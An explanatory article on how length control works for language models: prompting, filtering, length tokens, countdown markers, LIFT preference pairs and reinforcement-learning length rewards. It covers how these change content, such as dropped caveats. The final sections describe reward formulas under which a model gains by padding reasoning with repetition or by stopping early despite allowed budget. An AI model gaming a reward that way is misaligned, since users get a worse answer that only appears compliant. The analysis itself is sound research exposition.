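# How training and prompting language models for a target length changes what they say

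## Requested length, actual length and what counts as bias

Length control is any method that makes the length of a language model's answer follow a requested length. A student might ask for a 200-word summary, a developer might set a limit of 120 tokens, or a company might train its chatbot to keep replies brief. Changing the length often changes the content or style too. For example, the model may drop a caveat, add an example or turn paragraphs into bullet points. An off-target change is a change in content or style that accompanies the change in length but that nobody requested. Whether it also counts as a bias depends on what one compares the answer with, and more than one comparison is reasonable.

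The requested length is the number of words or tokens in the instruction. It can be an exact target ("write 50 words") or a maximum ("no more than 50 words"). The actual length is the number the model produces, and the natural length is the number it produces when the prompt doesn't mention length. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed answers with lists and tables by default.

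The length a user requests and the length a model writes often differ. *Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2024) observed that a large model writes more when asked for 25 words than for 10, but misses an exact target such as 17. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) still found precise control difficult.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives 100 tokens to 75 English words as a rule of thumb. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that ends the answer. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of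 the whole answer is then a product:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The length n is therefore random. A model asked the same question a hundred times will give answers of many different lengths, so its natural length for a prompt is a distribution of lengths.

Training changes p. After a first phase of learning to predict ordinary text, developers usually fine-tune the model by showing it prompts with good answers and adjusting it to make those answers more probable. They may then collect preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a mark on the better one. They can use these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score R. In the standard set-up, which *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also uses, the reward model is trained to predict the marks, assuming that answer 1 is marked better than answer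 2 with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). In reinforcement learning, the language model samples answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A judge is a person or model that picks the better of two answers. Developers use judges to label preference pairs and to rank finished models.

### Why people control length

Money is the plainest reason. Providers charge by the token, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for that model. By the rule of thumb above, a 120-word answer costs about 0.64 cents and a 40-word answer about 0.21 cents. A service that gives a million answers a day would pay roughly $6,400 a day for the longer answers or $2,100 for the shorter ones. A reasoning model produces written reasoning (chain of thought) before its answer, and OpenAI charges for those tokens as output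 even though the user does not see them. Short answers also arrive sooner, and OpenAI's help article on response length lists speed alongside cost and the avoidance of verbose replies.

Screen size also limits length. *A Large-Scale Multi-Length Headline Corpus* (Hitomi, Taguchi and colleagues, 2019) describes how digital editors at the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun write three headlines for the same article: up to 10 characters for digital signage, 13 for mobile phones and 26 for desktop computers. Voice assistants are limited by time rather than space. Song and colleagues give the example of a weather report where "rain at noon" may be all the listener needs, though some listeners will want the temperature too.

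Many AI judges favour long answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning on web questions in 2023, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and the added length accounted for all but 2% of the gain in reward. The tendency has lasted. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), ten of the twelve AI judges tested chose the longer answer more often than human annotators did. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, a Claude model leaned slightly toward shorter answers and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The bias in many judges is a reason to hold length fixed when using them to compare models.

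### Four operations

A developer who wants answers under 50 words can get them in four ways, and these do different things to p(y|x).

The crudest way to control length is to cut the answer off. The developer sets a ceiling, and the software stops the model when it gets there. The text before the cut is what the model would have written anyway, but the rest is lost, including the end of the sentence. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a field in every response that tells the developer whether the model finished naturally or hit the ceiling, so truncation is easy to detect. The loss can be considerable. Hitomi and colleagues compared the first 10 characters of 26-character headlines with the editors' own 10-character versions. The full long headlines contained 82% of the words in the short ones, but their first 10 characters contained only 29%, because the important words were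 often in the second half.

Filtering keeps the sentences whole. The developer samples many complete answers, throws away those of the wrong length and keeps the rest. If "short" means that an answer meets the limit, the probability of each short answer becomes

p(y | x, short) = p(y|x) / P(short|x)

and every other answer gets probability zero. The short answers keep their odds relative to one another, which is the sense in which filtering is perfect conditioning. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) makes this point about filtering in general and adds the drawback: there is no guarantee on how many draws it takes to find an answer that qualifies.

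Enforcing a rule token by token during sampling, by blocking any token that would make the rule impossible to meet, does not give the same probabilities as filtering finished outputs. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows why with a model that writes three-digit strings of 0s and 1s, all equally likely, under the rule that exactly one digit must be a 1. Filtering leaves 001, 010 and 100 with a probability of one third each. The token-by-token method does not account for how many valid endings each beginning has, so the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only 100 starts with 1, so it gets a probability of one half, and the other two get a quarter each.

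Most users ask for a length in the prompt. This replaces x with a different prompt x′, so the answer comes from p(y|x′), which need not equal the filtered distribution. The model has learned from its training text what tends to follow a request for brevity, and that may include a brisker tone or fewer qualifications. OpenAI also offers developers a verbosity setting (low, medium or high), which it describes as influencing the level of detail without setting a hard limit.

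Finally, the developer can use examples, preference pairs or rewards to train the model to follow length requests, which changes p itself. The model may learn to count better, and it may also learn whatever else the short training answers have in common.

In practice, people combine a requested length with a token ceiling. In one sample request, OpenAI asks for a summary of about 80 words and sets a ceiling of 120 tokens. Eighty words come to about 107 tokens, so the ceiling cuts off the answer only if it runs over the requested length by more than about 13 tokens.

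### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone asks a model whether a spoken agreement is legally binding. In 60% of samples, the model gives a hedged answer of about 120 words, saying that it generally is but that there are exceptions. In the other 40%, it gives a flat yes of about 40 words and mentions no exceptions. Lengths vary around those averages, and 1% of the hedged answers and 90% of the flat ones are under 50 words. A developer keeps only the answers under 50 words.

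| | Share of natural answers | Of these, under 50 words | Share of kept answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Flat | 40% | 90% | 98.4% |

Out of 1,000 samples, 366 survive: 6 hedged and 360 flat. The hedge has all but vanished, and the filter did exactly what it should. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

P(hedge | x, short) = P(hedge|x) · P(short | x, hedge) / P(short|x)

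Conditioning on short length leaves the share of hedged answers the same only if hedged answers are as likely to be short as answers in general. Answers with content that takes explaining are usually less likely to be short, so even perfect conditioning on length shifts content.

The 50-word limit did not require leaving out the exception. "Sales of land are the usual exception and need writing" is ten words, and an editor could make room for it by trimming something else. But the model in the example hardly ever writes short hedged answers, and a filter can only choose among answers the model writes.

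Selecting by length can also improve answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several samples of written reasoning for the same question, without requesting any particular length. Picking the sample with the shortest reasoning was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than picking the longest, presumably because reasoning that goes wrong tends to be longer. The mechanism is the same as in the toy example, except that here length is correlated with error.

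### The most probable output at each length

An older experiment looked directly at what models put at each length. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, took a Chinese-English translation model and a small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned to supply the last sentence of a five-sentence story. For lengths of up to 12 tokens they used exact search to find the mode, the single most probable output of that length. (Without a fixed length, the translation model's most probable output was an empty string for 57.7% of the source sentences, which is why they wanted to know what lay underneath.)

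The very short modes were often not full sentences. Above a certain length they were grammatical, and they became more detailed as they got longer. For a headline about a bombing at a Thai tourist site, the four-token mode was "Four people died", without a full stop. The mode included the country at eight tokens, the bomb at ten and the tourist zone at twelve. The modes for other inputs were worse, and one ten-token mode read "The best chemical substances were discussed when we."

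The story model's short outputs, by contrast, were complete sentences, but sometimes about something else. In one story, a girl named Kaylee is allowed to choose a puppy at a farm full of beagles. The five-token mode was "Kaylee cried." At eight tokens she picked a black lab, and at nine a beagle. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that five tokens may have been too few for a sentence with the right content, so the model's probability went to a grammatical sentence with different content. A reader would find the wrong dog much harder to notice than the broken-off translation.

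They also tried a method that needs less computation, at more realistic lengths. The software prevents the model from ending the text before the target length, then forces it to stop there. This often cut sentences off, including one that stopped at "It's not going to". A search guided by a second model, which predicted the remaining length as the text grew, more often reached a proper ending.

These models are tiny by present standards, and a mode is a single string, whereas the toy example concerns the whole distribution of answers. The results are best read as an early illustration that length and content are linked in the model's probabilities even before anyone requests a length or trains the model to produce one.

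### Two references for bias

A bias is a systematic departure from some reference, so anyone claiming that length control biases a model's answers needs to specify the reference. One possible reference is the set of answers the model naturally gives at that length, which is what filtering produces. The other is the answer the model would have given without a limit, after a competent editor has brought it to the requested length while keeping what matters most.

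In the toy example, the two references give biases that differ in direction as well as size. Suppose the developer's prompt now asks for fewer than 50 words, and the model includes the hedge 30% of the time. Natural answers of that length include it 1.6% of the time, so by the first reference the request has made the model hedge too much, by about 28 points. A careful editor would have kept the hedge wherever the natural answer had it, which is 60% of the time, so by the second reference the model hedges too little, by 30 points.

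The first reference suits a researcher who wants to know whether the length request does anything beyond selecting short answers. It needs only samples and no editor, but if one natural answer in 10,000 is short enough, finding each one takes about 10,000 draws. It also can't detect omissions that are already normal in the model's short answers. A model that drops every warning from its short answers, requested or not, passes this test, even though someone who has just made a spoken agreement to buy a field would get no warning. The careful edit is therefore the better standard for questions about what users lose.

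It is also harder to pin down, because competent editors disagree. In one example from Hitomi and colleagues, the print headline on Facebook's quarterly results credited the record profit to mobile advertising. The 26-character digital headline left that out and reported that the company was doubling its staff against fake news. Long targets are harder still, because the editor has to add material that the natural answer didn't contain.

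Some cases are still fairly clear. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives three answers to why the sky is blue, one for each verbosity setting. The medium answer states that scattering is roughly proportional to one over the fourth power of the wavelength. The high answer is much longer and adds haze, polarisation and the skies of Mars, but it replaces the formula with the statement that scattering "increases sharply" at shorter wavelengths. An editor given more room would be unlikely to delete the formula. However, one sample per setting cannot show whether the model's natural answers of that length usually contain it.

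## Training on examples and preference pairs labelled with a length

Developers can make a model meet length requests more accurately by fine-tuning it on answers labelled with their length. In the simplest version, they collect questions with good answers, label each answer with its word count, and train the model to produce the answer from the question and the label.

With unlimited data and a perfect learner, training on examples labelled with a length has the same effect as filtering the writers' answers by length. If their short answers about spoken agreements mostly left out the exceptions, the model's short answers will too.

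Real training sets usually contain only one answer to each question, so the model doesn't see the same question answered in both 10 words and 300. When a user wants a 10-word answer to a question that normally takes 300, the model has to rely on what it learned from 10-word answers to other questions. If those answers came from easier questions or less careful writers, the model also learns to associate the 10-word label with easier questions or less careful writing.

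### A length token in front of the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Model-Agnostic Method to Control Generated Length for Large Language Models*, introduced Ruler, a method that marks length with nine special tokens. Eight stand for lengths from 10 to 700 words, and one stands for anything over 800. If a training answer was within about five words of one of the eight lengths, they put that token immediately before the answer. When a user requests a length, the software converts it into the matching token and starts the answer with that token. If the user doesn't request one, the model first writes a length token itself, then an answer to fit it.

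The Ruler study trained six base models of 6 to 8 billion parameters with a length token and compared them with the chat versions of the same models, which got the length request in words. On average, the share of answers close to the target length was 28 percentage points higher with Ruler. For Mistral 7B, it was 51% with Ruler and 15% for the chat version. The chat versions were fine-tuned on different data, so the token may not explain the whole difference.

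The training answers came from three collections, whose shares varied widely with length. By the paper's counts, 88% of the candidate answers for the 10-word token came from OpenHermes, a synthetic dataset made for training assistants. For the token covering answers above 800 words, 78% came from LongForm and ELI5. ELI5 contains Reddit users' answers to each other's questions, and Li and colleagues kept the longest answer to each question. A model trained on this mixture could learn to write like a forum post when asked for more than 800 words. This is an inference from the sources of the data, since the paper reports word counts and benchmark scores, which would not show such a shift.

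Most benchmark scores were within two or three points of those for the same base models fine-tuned without the tokens. The largest changes were on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Yi-1.5-6B fell from 55.3 to 49.9 and Gemma 7B rose from 41.1 to 45.7. None of these benchmarks sets a target length for answers.

A later comparison was less favourable to Ruler. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same answers, one with Ruler and one with the length request written as an ordinary sentence. The Ruler version missed word targets by 21 words on average, and the other by 28. But an AI judge scoring correctness and helpfulness gave the Ruler version 6.70, against 8.08 for the other and 8.06 for the model before this training. Since the answers were the same, their topics and style can't explain the gap. The paper suggests that the new token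 may disturb the model's normal writing.

### Countdowns

A label at the start gives the target length, but the model still has to keep track as it writes. An older approach puts a countdown into the position encoding, the signal that gives a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) each token's place in the text. At step t, an ordinary encoding carries the number t, while a countdown for a requested length L carries L − t, the length still to come. Song and colleagues credit a version of this to Takase and Okazaki (2019). They add that such methods have to be in place from the first phase of training and do much worse when added only at fine-tuning, which rules them out for most people working with a large ready-made model.

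Their own method, Hansel, moves the countdown into the text as marker tokens, which the software hides from the reader. For a 25-word summary with a marker every ten words, the training example opens with a marker for 25 words left. A marker for 20 left follows after five words, then one for 10, and one for zero at the end. The model learns to write the markers along with the words.

If the zero marker always falls at the end of the text, the model learns to stop there whether or not it has finished. In one test, a customer wanted a hotel with free wifi and had ruled out guest houses. The model recommended a guest house along with a hotel, then broke off after the single word "Any?" Song and colleagues fixed the abrupt endings by placing the zero marker slightly before the end in a fifth of the training examples, so that the text sometimes continued past zero. After this change, the model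 named only the hotel and offered to book it.

When Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, was trained with Hansel, its news summaries missed their target length by 0.4 words on average, compared with 1.6 words when the training examples stated the length only in the prompt. The gap was wider for lengths unlike those in training. For 130-word replies in everyday conversation, the error was 2 words with Hansel and 19 words without it.

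Quality scores hardly changed, but Song and colleagues measured quality only when the requested length was that of the human-written reference, and so suited the material. For unusual lengths, they report only the counting error and a few samples. One sample article describes a device that makes electricity from urine. The 20-word summary mentions the urine, but the five-word one, "Scientists have invented a generator," leaves it out, although "Scientists turn urine into electricity" is also five words.

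A model trained with a countdown can also learn what writers do near the end of a text. Ten words before the end, a customer-service reply may turn to a closing question, and a news summary may have reached its least important fact. The model could learn to write such endings whenever it sees the ten-word marker, though Song and colleagues did not test for this.

They found that leaving length out of the training also has a drawback. When they fine-tuned Phi-2 on customer-service dialogues without lengths, adding a length request at use lowered its quality score from 3.59 to 1.86. When the training prompts included lengths, the score was 3.55.

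### Counting errors and outside help

Song and colleagues designed the markers on the assumption that models count badly. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, published in January 2026, tested how well they do. Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters summarized government reports with targets between 100 and 400 tokens, and each then estimated the length of its own summaries. Their estimates were fairly accurate for short texts, but the errors grew steadily with length, and the models also missed longer targets by more. Llama 3.1 8B counted words much better than tokens and was also better at hitting word targets, which supports the idea that poor counting partly explains poor length control.

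The study's remedy is software that pauses the model at the end of each sentence, inserts the number of tokens or words used so far, and lets the model continue. This needs no training, only an explanation in the prompt. On the government reports, it cut Qwen3-8B's average length error from 52 tokens to 23, while the quality score fell slightly, from 4.96 to 4.84.

On ELI5 questions, the same model lost more quality. The share of answers within 10 tokens of the target rose from 9% to 37%, but the average error stayed at about 60 tokens and the quality score dropped from 7.83 to 6.78. The paper's explanation for the drop is that the model sometimes "blindly reaches the target length" regardless of the quality of the answer. Adding one worked example to the prompt brought quality back to 7.83 and the error down to 10 tokens, so feedback on length doesn't have to hurt the answer. Llama 3.1 8B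 lost almost no quality even without the example.

### Relabelling after the fact

The study's other way to repair quality was training. The method does not require answers that already match the requested length. If the prompt asks for 300 tokens and the model writes 262, the developer changes the request to 262, give or take up to 10 at random, and trains on the corrected pair, so every answer is within 10 tokens of the length requested.

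After this training, Qwen3-8B's average error on ELI5 fell from 60 tokens to 24, and its quality score rose slightly, from 7.83 to 8.14. With both training and the sentence-by-sentence counter, the error was 16 tokens and the quality score was 8.01. But the share of answers with exactly the right number of sentences fell from 49% to 19% when the model trained without the counter.

Relabelling avoids importing another writer's style because the model wrote the answers itself, but it preserves the model's existing habits at each length. If the answers were written without a length request, perfect training again has the same effect as filtering answers by length, so a model whose short answers usually omit a caveat will go on omitting it. The 2026 study instead used answers to random length requests, which may introduce another flaw. An answer that the model began when asked for 400 tokens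 but ended at 250 becomes an example of a 250-token answer, even if its opening is far too slow for that length.

### Evidence that training on lengths does little harm

Schenke and Baumann (2025), in *Controlled Diversity*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow length requests, one on answers written by ChatGPT and the other on answers Llama itself had written before this training. To each question they added a request that matched the length of the existing answer, given in characters, letters, seconds of speech or centimetres of print. For the copy trained on ChatGPT's answers, fine-tuning reduced the average deviation from the target from 108% to 6%, and further training on preference pairs reduced it to 3%.

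They checked for damage with a grammar checker and a semantic similarity score, which compares the overall meaning of two texts. Neither showed any relevant deterioration. The copy trained on Llama's answers stayed as close to the reference answers as the original model was, but its lengths were somewhat less accurate. The copy trained on ChatGPT's answers became more like ChatGPT. Its training answers all sounded like ChatGPT, although the length label included no instruction to do so. In the paper's samples, three of the seven answers to one question open with "As an AI language model".

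This is evidence against the idea that training on lengths generally ruins answers, but it is weaker evidence about facts and caveats. In the same samples, the model is asked how fast an unladen swallow flies. Asked for 50 characters, it gives 80 miles per hour; asked for 100, it gives 30. At 150, it calls the question a joke and says the speed can't be measured. At 250, it gives 80 to 100 and then adds that some species can reach 25. Schenke and Baumann point out that semantic similarity picks up little of this. All the answers are grammatical and concern the speed of swallows. However, the samples do not show that the requested length caused the changes, because there is only one answer at each length, and a model this uncertain might give a different speed every time, even at the same length.

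A dropped caveat would be just as hard to detect, since one missing sentence barely changes the overall meaning of a long answer. The test was also fairly easy, because the requested lengths came from existing answers to the questions and were mostly long, so the model rarely had to shorten an answer much. When it had to, it missed even the requested length, producing 74 characters when asked for 10.

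### Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) applies length labels to preference pairs. Its method, Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), starts with 3,200 questions from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each question comes with the answers that human annotators ranked first and second.

The first step removes pairs whose lengths differ by fewer than 10 words. Each remaining pair then yields two new ones, with a sentence in front of the question asking for an answer of so many words "or less". In one copy the limit is 10 words above the longer answer, so both answers meet it. In the other, the limit falls at random between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer meets it. If that happens to be the worse answer, it becomes the winner. With invented lengths of 90 and 180 words:

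| Better answer | Limit | Winner in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 180 words | 190 words | Better answer |
| 180 words | 130 words | Worse answer |
| 90 words | 190 words | Better answer |
| 90 words | 130 words | Better answer |

The model then trains on the original and the new pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. For a winner y₊ and a loser y₋, the loss is

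−log σ( β [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is a copy of it from before training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Lowering the loss makes the winner more probable relative to the loser than it was under π₀.

LIFT controls length well. Llama 2 70B exceeded its limits in 65.8% of answers after ordinary DPO and in 7.1% after LIFT. The rate stayed below 10% even when the limits were cut to a tenth. The trained models also won more comparisons under a limit, though any answer over the limit lost automatically. Without a length request, their win rates were about the same as after ordinary DPO. On MT-Bench, Llama 2 70B's score for mathematics, coding and reasoning fell from 5.30 to 4.77, while its score for the other subjects rose from 8.74 to 9.21. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so neither change is strong evidence of a real difference.

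The paper reports 1,083 reversed pairs in the new data, but the correct number is almost certainly 1,894, which makes 32% of the new pairs reversed rather than 18%. In the original data, 223 pairs are of nearly equal length, 1,083 have a shorter better answer and 1,894 have a longer one. By the rule, each of the 1,894 should produce a reversed pair. The reported total for the new data, 5,954, is exactly twice 1,083 + 1,894, as the rule requires. The paper could instead have swapped the counts of shorter and longer winners, but this is unlikely, because a later study of OpenAssistant pairs chosen in the same way found the better answer longer in 60% of cases, and 1,894 out of 3,200 is 59%.

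### Does "brief" come to mean "like the rejected answer"?

In 1,894 (64%) of the 2,977 pairs where the limit falls between the two answers' lengths, the winner is the answer that people liked less. DPO trains the model towards whatever distinguishes the winner from the loser, including differences other than length. If the lower-ranked answers were also vaguer or less accurate, the model may learn to be vaguer and less accurate whenever the limit is tight. This is an inference from the method, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does not test it.

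The effect may well be small. The losing answers were the second-best that volunteers had written, so many were probably decent. The same two answers also appear with a loose limit, where the better one wins, so comparing the limit with the length is enough to explain why the worse one wins under a tight limit. However, in one of the paper's samples, a trained model asked for handwriting help in at most 20 words gave a 12-word reply that contained no advice.

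Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a test in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They extended LIFT with requests for a given number of words "or more" and trained reward models on the results. Some reward models were trained on the original pairs plus only those pairs in which the length request reversed the human ranking, and others on the original pairs plus only those in which it did not.

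To measure whether the reward models could still recognise the better answer, Cai and colleagues needed a test that length could not give away. Their ordinary reward models relied on it heavily: one picked the better answer 96% of the time when it was at least 100 words longer and 9% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter. So they had GPT-4o rewrite the test pairs to make the better answer the shorter one in half of them and the longer one in the other half. These are the percentages of correct choices, where 50% is chance:

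| Reward model built on | No length labels | Ranking kept | Ranking reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8 | 63.2 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6 | 56.7 | 60.1 |

Reversed pairs did worse in three of the four cases, though by less than a point in one of them, and better by 3.5 points in the fourth. On average they did 1.7 points worse, which weakly supports the inference. The test questions contained no length request, and the reversed pairs included requests for both long and short answers, so the experiment measures general damage to the reward model's judgement rather than what a model writes when asked to be brief. Testing the latter would require training two models on the same tight limits, one with the lower-ranked answers as winners and the other with carefully shortened versions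 of the better answers, and comparing what they write.

Cai and colleagues also trained models to write answers with the extended method, but the answers were far too short. With limits averaging 180 words, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 24 words on average and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 35. GPT-4o preferred these answers to those of the same models before this training in at most 3% of cases. The balance of the training pairs may explain this. The shorter answer wins in 36% of the original OpenAssistant pairs, but in 68% of pairs once LIFT has added its limits, so a model can do fairly well by treating "or less" as a request to be very short and ignoring the number. The original LIFT models did not have this problem, however. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote longer answers under a limit after LIFT than after ordinary DPO, 161 words against 143, and broke the limit less often. The very short answers may therefore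 result from the extension or from how Cai and colleagues trained their models.

### Holding the answer fixed and changing the request

Their alternative, which Cai and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, is to compare two prompts for one answer instead of two answers to one prompt. Take the better answer y₊ and add to the question x a length request that y₊ breaks, giving x₁. The reward model R learns that y₊ deserves a higher score as an answer to x than to x₁:

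P(x preferred to x₁ | y₊) = exp R(x, y₊) / (exp R(x, y₊) + exp R(x₁, y₊))

The second comparison uses the worse answer y₋ and a prompt x₂, which adds to x a length request that y₋ meets. The reward model learns to score y₋ higher with x₂ than with x. Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so the answer's accuracy, tone and care cannot account for the preference, and the model is never trained to score the worse answer above the better one.

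Both halves are necessary. When trained on only the first, the reward model gave lower scores whenever the prompt included a length request, whether or not the answer met it. Training on only the second caused a similar problem. In both cases, the model was worse than chance at identifying which of two equivalent answers fitted a length limit.

Across the two halves, broken requests always accompany better answers and met requests always accompany worse ones. A reward model could therefore get every training comparison right by judging the answer's quality, without counting words. The test with equivalent answers makes this shortcut unlikely, because a reward model using it would do no better than chance, and the May 2025 version of the paper reports scores between 85% and 93%. On the test of quality, the same reward models scored 70% to 73%, well above everything in the table.

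The method also worked for training models to write. Under the same limits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 108 words and never exceeded the limit. GPT-4o chose its answers over the untrained model's in 51% of cases, compared with 3% for the extended LIFT. GPT-4o had instructions to value conciseness, which may have raised the 51% slightly, but it had the same instructions when it rejected the 24-word answers. All the models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

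### Where models represent length

Whether training can change length without changing content depends partly on whether the model represents the two separately. If it does, a length label could act on the representation of length alone. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for a separate representation of length in Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models. The models had to shorten a single sentence by deleting its less important words. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at each step and trained a small separate network to predict from it how many tokens the model had written so far.

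The output of the second layer's attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens) gave the best predictions. In Llama 2 7B, it accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the number of tokens already written, depending on the prompt. But a model can represent how much it has written without representing where it will stop. Since the model receives information about position anyway, finding it in an early layer is not very surprising.

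Moon and colleagues came closer to controlling length in a second experiment. They found the individual units in that layer that best predicted the count and multiplied their activity by a constant while the model wrote. When the prompt stated the length of the sentence and the number of tokens to keep, negative multipliers made the summaries longer and positive ones made them shorter. With less specific prompts, positive multipliers did not shorten the summaries. Changing the units that predicted the count worst had little effect.

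The summaries' overlap with the reference summaries mostly stayed about the same or rose, although it fell slightly with large multipliers and less specific prompts. Moon and colleagues conclude that length is partly separate from meaning inside these models. A developer could therefore plausibly adjust length with little effect on content, at least when the task is to delete words from one sentence. To answer a legal question in 50 words, a model must also decide which exceptions to keep, and the experiment doesn't show that this decision is separate from length.

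## Training with a reward for hitting a length

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow length requests without example answers of the right length. A formula, rather than a reward model, scores each answer for correctness and length. Correctness has to be easy to check, so researchers have mostly used mathematics problems with known answers. They train reasoning models, and most of the tokens these models learn to add or cut are in the written reasoning.

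Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, typically 8 to 16. If answer i has the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. An answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If all the answers to an easy problem are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so length alone determines which become more likely.

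### An exact target

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a request such as "Think for 3000 tokens" to each problem. Write N for the requested length and n for the actual length, and let C be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

r = C − α · |N − n|

They set α to 0.0003, so every 100 tokens of error, in either direction, cost 0.03.

Suppose the prompt asks for 3,000 tokens and the model can solve the problem in 300. If it stops there, it is 2,700 tokens short and scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If it stretches the same solution to 3,000 tokens, it scores 1.0. The formula doesn't distinguish useful checks from repetition, so the model gains 0.81 whether or not the extra tokens help. Aggarwal and Welleck intended the model to reach the target even when fewer tokens would do.

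With short targets, the model may earn more reward by stopping at the target than by continuing until it solves the problem. A correct answer that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens scores below zero, which is worse than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. Misses that large were rarely possible in training, but smaller ones can also make stopping early score higher. Suppose the prompt asks for 500 tokens, and the model has a 20% chance of solving the problem in 500 tokens and a 60% chance in 2,000. Stopping at 500 earns 0.20 on average. Running over by 1,500 tokens lowers the reward by 0.45, so the longer attempt averages only 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, even though it is three times as likely to be correct.

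The length reward also applies to wrong answers. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the answer closest to the target length has the highest advantage, and the update makes it more likely.

The easiest way for a model to reach a long target is to repeat itself. *LARFT* (2026), whose reinforcement learning step scores length alone, discards samples with repetitive loops before computing the advantages. L1's correctness term somewhat discourages loops that ruin the answer, but not padding that leaves the answer correct.

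### L1's results

Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 700 steps on 40,000 mathematics problems. They drew target lengths at random from between 100 and 4,000 tokens.

On mathematics benchmarks, the average length was within about 3% of the target, but that average hides errors because long and short answers cancel out. The root-mean-square error was 18%, so individual answers were often well off target. In other subjects the average was also off, by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. The errors on general knowledge were mainly at long targets, where extra reasoning is of little use. Another 500 steps of training cut the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10%, but the model gave slightly fewer correct answers at long targets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that a model that keeps closer to its target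 has less freedom to use extra tokens on hard problems.

L1 scored only about 1% below a version of the same model trained without length targets, and most of that gap came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. However, both models had been trained with answers capped at about 4,000 tokens. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared L1 with the original model at its full length and found a larger gap. L1 averaged 44.6% over four mathematics benchmarks, and the original model averaged 51.1%. The length targets probably don't account for the whole difference, because the original model's accuracy fell to 48.4% when Liu and colleagues trained it with the same cap and no length term in the reward.

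L1's results at short lengths are evidence against the concern that length training makes short answers worse. At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, its accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the original model's under S1, a method that interrupts the reasoning when the tokens run out and forces an answer. S1 is a weak baseline because the model isn't given the limit in advance and so can't adjust its reasoning to fit. A non-reasoning Qwen model of the same size, which naturally writes about 750 tokens, is a stricter comparison. It scored 41.0%, and L1 scored 41.2% at the same length. A second version of L1, trained with a maximum length, scored 46.2%. At similar lengths, this version also slightly outscored GPT-4o, a far larger model from 2024.

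L1 had trained heavily on competition mathematics, so its lead over the Qwen model may come as much from that training as from the length targets. Even so, a model can evidently learn to reason better in 500 tokens than it does when someone cuts off its usual reasoning at 500. The benchmarks check only the final answer to a mathematics problem, so they provide little evidence about caveats in ordinary prose.

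### A maximum limit

For the second version, Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 for another 120 steps with a different reward:

r = C · clip(α · (N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. With α again at 0.0003 and a limit of 3,000 tokens, a correct answer of 300 tokens comes to 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31, which the clip reduces to 1. A correct answer of exactly 3,000 tokens scores 0.5. Any correct answer of 1,333 tokens or fewer gets the maximum reward of 1.

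Padding therefore does not raise the model's reward, but stopping early can, even when the model is well within the limit. If the model has an 80% chance of being right after 3,000 tokens, its expected reward is 0.40. If it stops at 1,333 tokens with a 45% chance, its expected reward is 0.45. The reward thus favours leaving out 1,667 tokens of reasoning that the user had allowed for and that would have nearly doubled the chance of a correct answer.

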